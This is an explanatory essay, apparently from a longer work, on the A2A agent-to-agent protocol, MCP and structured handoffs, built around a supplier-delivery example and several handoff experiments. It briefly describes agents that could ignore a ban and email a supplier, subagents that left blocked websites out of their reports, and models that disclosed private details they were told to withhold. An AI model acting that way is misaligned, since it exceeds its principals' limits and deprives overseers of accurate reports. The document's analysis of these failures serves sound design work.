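Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 dates from 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list the same version for a November 2026 product update. More than 150 organisations support the protocol, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. The protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) notes that standards like this could let a business mix agents from several providers without building a custom connection for each pair.

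The protocol has four main objects:

- An agent card is a file, usually at a fixed address on the agent's website, that describes the agent, its skills and how to connect to it.
- A message consists of one or more parts. Each part holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data.
- A task is a piece of work with its own ID and a current state, such as "working".
- An artifact is a result of the task, such as a report.

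In A2A, the receiving agent is opaque to the client, the agent or program that sends the request. The client doesn't see the receiving agent's tools, memory or plans. The receiving agent doesn't see the client's earlier conversation either, so it depends on the message as much as a subagent in Claude Code does.

### A task from request to result

Suppose the purchasing company keeps its contracts with an outside records service, whose agent accepts A2A tasks. The company's orchestrator first downloads the agent's card, which lists a skill called "delivery review". A skill entry has fields for a description, example requests and the types of content the agent accepts, but no standard field for the details a request must include.

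The orchestrator then sends a message. The agent could answer a simple request with a message, but for this job it opens a task with an ID. The task's state is first "submitted" and then "working".

When a search turns up two companies called Northgate, the agent changes the task's state to "input required" and attaches a question. The orchestrator answers in a new message with the same task ID, and the work continues. In an example from the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client asks for a flight without naming any cities, and the agent asks where the traveller is flying from and to.

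Another state, "authorisation required", covers actions that need approval. If the records agent was about to email Northgate Packaging, it could stop and ask. An orchestrator that is also carrying out an A2A task can put its own task into the same state, which passes the request up the chain. The request could then reach the purchasing manager, who banned contact. But the agent will stop only if its developer or its own judgment makes it treat an email as needing approval.

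When the agent finishes, it sets the state to "completed" and returns an artifact listing the late deliveries. A task can also end as "failed", "canceled" or "rejected", and "rejected" means the agent decided not to do the work. A finished task can't restart, so if the manager also wants to know about damaged cartons, the orchestrator has to open a new task, which can refer to the old one.

Agents can also agree on the scope of the work before committing to it. *Life of a Task* describes agents that negotiate by message before opening a task. This restores the chance to accept or refuse a task, which the Contract Net offered in 1980.

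A2A's task states make unanswered questions easier to detect. Under A2A, the EntCollabBench task with the unanswered question about a missing article would have remained in the "input required" state, where a program could find it and send a reminder. Like FIPA's "not-understood" reply, the state helps only when an agent detects that something is missing.

A2A also separates results from messages about the work. Agents should put results in artifacts, because a client that loses its connection may miss messages, and the agent decides which ones to keep in the task's history. In the search experiment, subagents failed to mention websites that had blocked them. An A2A agent should record such a problem in the artifact, since a progress message might not reach the client.

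The A2A specification, though carefully written, has a passage that can be read two ways. According to its description of sending a message, the operation "MUST return immediately". In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the operation waits by default until the task ends or needs input. The specification names one formal file as the authority on requests and responses, and Google's reference appears to reproduce that file, so waiting is probably the correct reading. Ghumare also describes waiting as the default and warns that it can make a twenty-minute job time out. Naming an authoritative file serves the same purpose as an order of precedence in a government contract.

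### Northgate as an A2A message

The orchestrator could use A2A to send its original nine-word request unchanged: "Look into Northgate's late deliveries and report any breach." An A2A message needs only an ID, a role that identifies the sender as client or agent, and at least one part, which can be text like this request.

A better version could look like this, with invented names for the fields in the data part:

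```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-0018",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {
        "text": "List the late deliveries and report whether they breach the agreement. If this text conflicts with the data below, ask."
      },
      {
        "data": {
          "supplierId": "S-104",
          "agreementId": "A-2025-17",
          "deliveriesFrom": "2026-01-01",
          "lateAfter": "date required by the agreement",
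          "mayContact": []
        }
      },
      {
        "text": "Find out whether Northgate's late deliveries this year breach our 2025 supply agreement. Do not contact them.",
        "metadata": {"source": "manager's request, word for word"}
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The improvement comes from the content of the parts. A2A would have accepted the message without any of the five data fields or the manager's request. The table shows what A2A does about each fault in the original handoff and which required field would have exposed it.

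| Fault in the original handoff | Removed by A2A's own structure? | Required field that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| "Northgate" fits two companies | No | Supplier number |
| "Late" can mean past the promised date or past the contract date | No | Which due date counts |
| No period and no agreement | No | First delivery date and agreement number |
| No ban on contact | No | People the agent may contact |
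| "Any breach" is broader than the manager's question | No | None that is simple, so the fault stays in the text |

A required field helps because the orchestrator has to find the information to fill it. To enter a supplier number, it would have to look up Northgate, and the search would probably show both companies. Filling in the list of permitted contacts would probably remind it of the manager's ban.

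Like an ontology, the fields depend on their designers' foresight. An orchestrator can also fill in a field wrongly, and the haulier's number would mislead the records agent just as the word "song" misled the subagent in the search experiment. Even when a field states a ban correctly, an agent can read it and still disobey.

### Making a field compulsory

A2A lets developers add such fields through extensions. Each extension has its own identifier, which should include a version number, and can define typed data for messages to carry. One of the specification's examples adds a latitude and longitude to a request for nearby restaurants.

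The records service could publish an extension for supplier enquiries and mark it as required on its agent card. A client that didn't declare support for the extension would get an error before any work began. The service would still have to check that the fields were present and valid, because a client can declare support and then leave out the supplier number. A2A requires agents to validate their inputs and recommends that errors identify what was wrong.

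The protocol gives less protection to a client that wants to impose its own limit, because only the agent's card can mark an extension as required. If the client uses an extension that the agent doesn't support, the agent should normally ignore it and carry on. Agents should also ignore fields they don't recognise, so that old software keeps working with new messages. Ignoring unfamiliar content is sensible for a formatting preference but dangerous for a prohibition. If the orchestrator put the ban on contact only in an optional extension, an agent without that extension could accept the task, ignore the ban and email Northgate without violating the protocol. The orchestrator should check the card first and repeat the ban in the text.

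The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is stricter about inputs because it connects agents to tools. According to Ghumare, agents use MCP to work with a tool or resource and A2A to delegate work to another agent. Each MCP tool has a schema that can make some inputs compulsory. A search tool that accepted only supplier numbers could reveal that there are two Northgates even after a vague handoff, since the subagent would have to look up a number first. A typed input would also have caught the missing name "file_data" in *AppSci-Bench* if somebody had listed it as required.

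A tool's schema can enforce a limit too. If the email tool required an approval number for any message to a supplier, and checked that number against a list, a subagent without one couldn't write to Northgate, no matter what its handoff left out. But a schema normally checks only that a value is present and has the right type, so it would accept the haulier's supplier number.

MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets a tool's server ask the user for missing information during a task. The server sends a short form, which the user can fill in, decline or cancel. The form for Northgate might offer the two company names. Elicitation asks the person who knows the answer, whereas an A2A agent's question goes to the client, which may be another agent that has to guess. It also interrupts that person, so it suits questions that the orchestrator can't answer from the original request.

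### Formats that agents write themselves

Somebody has to design each extension and tool, which is hard to justify for a request that may come only once. Agora, which Marro and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the agents do this work. Two agents start by communicating in natural language. If they often exchange the same kind of request, they agree on a written protocol for it, and each can then write a small program to handle those messages without calling a language model. They return to natural language when something unusual comes up or the program fails.

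In a demonstration with 100 agents, this cost about a fifth as much as using natural language throughout. The result reflects the models and prices of 2024, but most of the saving came from calling a model less often, which would still save money today. If two agents spend $1 on negotiating a format and writing the programs, and save 2 cents on each later exchange, they recover the cost after 50 exchanges. That would take almost a year for a weekly query about delivery dates, but only one day for a warehouse that sends 50 queries a day.

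A2A's extensions offer a similar choice between prose and a fixed format, but a developer normally publishes the format in advance, so a person has a chance to notice a bad definition. But if two agents negotiate their own format, they may both take "late" to mean past the promised date, and their programs would then apply that reading to every later request without any model rereading the words.

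### Structured and free-text handoffs compared

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fixed format preserves the kind of limit that the Northgate orchestrator dropped. They wrote 36 short scenarios from areas such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each contained facts that the next agent needed, along with private details and limits on their use, such as "for the scheduler only". Three models wrote handoffs in five formats, the strictest of which was a schema with typed fields for facts, limits and background.

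Another model then scored each limit 1 if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if it was paraphrased, 0.35 if it was weakened and 0 if it was missing. A handoff that preserved one of two limits and weakened the other to "use discretion" would average 0.675. The table gives the average for each format.

| Format of the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.976 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
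| Free text with a length limit | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Instruction to keep the limits | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Template with fixed sections | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| Typed schema | 0.938 | 0.834 | 0.847 |

The schema preserved the limits less well than free text with two of the three models, and less well than the template with all three. It also preserved slightly fewer of the necessary facts than free text with every model. Schema handoffs were 4 to 8.5 times as long as the original text, compared with 1.6 to 3 times for free text, so brevity doesn't explain the losses.

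Each figure comes from 36 handoffs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The original texts averaged 29 words, much shorter than a real conversation, and the models are weaker than current frontier models. Still, the results count against the idea that a field for limits is enough to preserve them. With every model, an instruction to keep the limits did at least as well as the schema. The template, which is closest to Anthropic's four-part brief, had the highest average.

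A strict cap on length lowered scores much more than any of the formats did. When the models had only 25 words, the scores for limits fell to between 0.56 and 0.69, while those for facts stayed at 0.97 or higher. The Northgate handoff fits this pattern, since it mentions the supplier and the deliveries but not the ban.

Wang and colleagues also tested how often the next agent disclosed a private detail it had received. They varied only the wording of the limit on disclosure and collected 48 outputs for each wording. GPT-5-mini disclosed the detail 44 times with no limit, 35 times with "use discretion", 6 times with "please consider not disclosing", and twice with a direct prohibition. The other two models showed the same sharp drop between the vague phrase and the polite request. Evidently the limit needs to make clear which action it rules out, and a blunt tone adds little.

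In another test, every fact came with a typed list of the audiences allowed to see it. Wang and colleagues recommend typed fields, though a direct prohibition in prose had done about as well. With typed fields, the models disclosed the detail in 4 of 144 outputs (48 per model), all 4 from Qwen. With the prose prohibition, they disclosed it in 5 of 144, 2 each from GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek and 1 from Qwen.

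The researchers had also filled in the lists themselves, from an answer key. When they made 30% of the audience labels wrong, disclosures rose to 11 of 48 for GPT-5-mini and 15 of 48 for DeepSeek. When they reversed the permissions, GPT-5-mini disclosed the detail 44 times, as often as with no limit. An orchestrator would have to fill in the lists without an answer key, and the first part of the study shows that models lose some limits when they fill in a schema.

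Sun and colleagues provide more favourable evidence for fixed formats. When a model shortened handoffs but kept a fixed set of fields, 27.8% of them weakened or lost the binding condition, compared with 97.2% after several rounds of ordinary summarising. None of the handoffs with fixed fields led to a forbidden action. The ordinary summaries also differed in framing and number of rounds, so the fields may account for only part of the gap.

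The studies also suggest attaching a label such as "prohibition" after the handoff is written rather than before. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, adding a label to the finished handoff stopped the forbidden actions. Wang and colleagues instead changed the label in the original text from "context" to "instructions" before a model summarised it. This changed the score by at most about 0.07, sometimes for the worse. A program could bypass the summary by copying labelled prohibitions into the message after the model has written the rest.

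Both studies used invented tasks, and neither sent its handoffs through A2A. They don't show whether a whole task succeeds more often with a typed message than with a good brief.

### Terms for delegating a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, offers designers a starting point for deciding which fields to require. It defines delegation as dividing up work while also transferring authority and responsibility, setting boundaries and establishing trust. The framework is based on research into human organisations and on safety requirements, so it gives designers questions to answer but reports no measured gains.

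They list eleven properties of a task that affect how an agent should delegate it, including its cost, duration and difficulty. Four of them bear directly on the Northgate request:

- Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. Tomašev and colleagues give sending an external email as an example of an irreversible action, which needs stricter control.
- Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. The manager can compare a list of late deliveries with the records, while a judgment about whether they amount to a breach may need a lawyer.
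- Contextuality is how much background the task needs and how sensitive it is. The records agent needs the manager's request, but it doesn't need the rest of the conversation, which might include plans to replace the supplier.
- Constraints are the operational, legal and ethical limits, such as the ban on contact.

The delegator also has to decide how much freedom to give the other agent and how to monitor it. Monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by events. A2A offers roughly the same options, since a client can keep a connection open for updates, ask for the state at intervals or have the agent notify it of changes. All three show the client only what the agent reports. To catch an email to Northgate before it was sent, the company would need control over the email tool.

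None of A2A's standard message fields covers authority, reversibility or how the client will check the result. A developer could add these in an extension, but eleven compulsory fields would be too many for most requests. An orchestrator that has to rate the "subjectivity" of a file search, for example, will probably enter something meaningless. As with any written term, whether to include a field depends on how much effort it takes and how much it would help. A field for permitted contacts takes little effort to fill in and can prevent serious harm, so it belongs in every supplier enquiry. Duration needs a field only if a slow answer would be useless.

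Tomašev and colleagues also draw on the authority gradient, a term from aviation for a large gap in rank or experience that keeps people from communicating. A senior person may give an incomplete instruction because they assume the junior one knows the rest, and the junior one may not dare to question it. Training to follow instructions and please users may similarly make a subagent less likely to question an incomplete instruction.

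The danger grows along a chain of agents that each accept any request that doesn't break an obvious rule, because a small mistake by the first can reach the last without any of them objecting. The proposed remedy is for agents to recognise when a request that looks harmless is too ambiguous in its context, and to challenge it or ask a person. The experiments with clarifying questions suggest that recognising the ambiguity is the hard part.

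Tomašev and colleagues recommend steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks, which works against this remedy because, as they warn, a steep gradient discourages questions. Questions are most useful when a task is irreversible. The two aims are compatible if the gradient limits only what an agent may do and leaves it free to question an instruction. The records agent would then need permission to email Northgate but not to ask which Northgate the orchestrator meant.

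### Whether agents should use human language

Some researchers think that better fields and clearer prose both miss the underlying problem. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that language is a poor medium for agents because models don't compute in words. A model represents a situation as a long list of numbers, and it has to reduce this internal state to a sequence of words before another agent can read it. They write this as

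$$f: \mathcal{H} \to \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of possible internal states, $\mathcal{L}$ the set of possible texts and $f$ the step from a state to a text. Many states lead to the same text, so the receiver can't work backwards to the one the sender was in. For example, an orchestrator that counts from the promised date and one that counts from the contract date may both write "late". Zhou and colleagues argue that such errors add up as agents exchange more messages. In their view A2A and MCP don't solve this, since both still rely on human language to carry the meaning.

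The mathematics shows that a message contains less than the sender's internal state, but not that the receiver needs the rest. A subagent can do its job well if the message contains the few facts it needs. The errors also needn't add up, because agents can correct them. For example, asking which date counts would settle which of the two meanings of "late" applies.

A perfect copy of the sender's state would also include its mistakes. GPT-5 misidentified "The Night We Met" as a song, and if it had passed on its internal state instead of a sentence, the subagent would presumably have received the same error. The missing ban on contact supports Zhou and colleagues better, because the orchestrator's state might still have reflected the ban. But forwarding the manager's own words would also have solved that problem.

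Zhou and colleagues accept that natural language makes agents easier for people to supervise. This is a considerable advantage, because people find most handoff faults by reading the messages. If the agents in the search experiment had exchanged lists of numbers, the researchers would have had no simple way to find the cause of the wrong answer. Typed fields keep this advantage, because a manager can read an empty list of permitted contacts almost as easily as a sentence.

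Prose can also describe situations that no designer foresaw. A form with a field for the supplier's number would have no place for the news that Northgate Packaging had become insolvent. The orchestrator could explain this in two sentences, and an agent that had never encountered the situation could probably act on the explanation.

Exchanging internal states would be especially difficult for the agents that A2A is meant to connect. Zhou and colleagues note that even similar models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, can respond differently to the same prompt, and they consider this a drawback of natural language. Differences between models are at least as great an obstacle to exchanging internal states, because models from different companies have no common internal code. Zhou and colleagues also suggest training new models from the start to share intentions and communicate in a structured way.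 That might work for a company that runs all the agents itself, but a purchasing department and an outside records service would first have to adopt the same kind of model.
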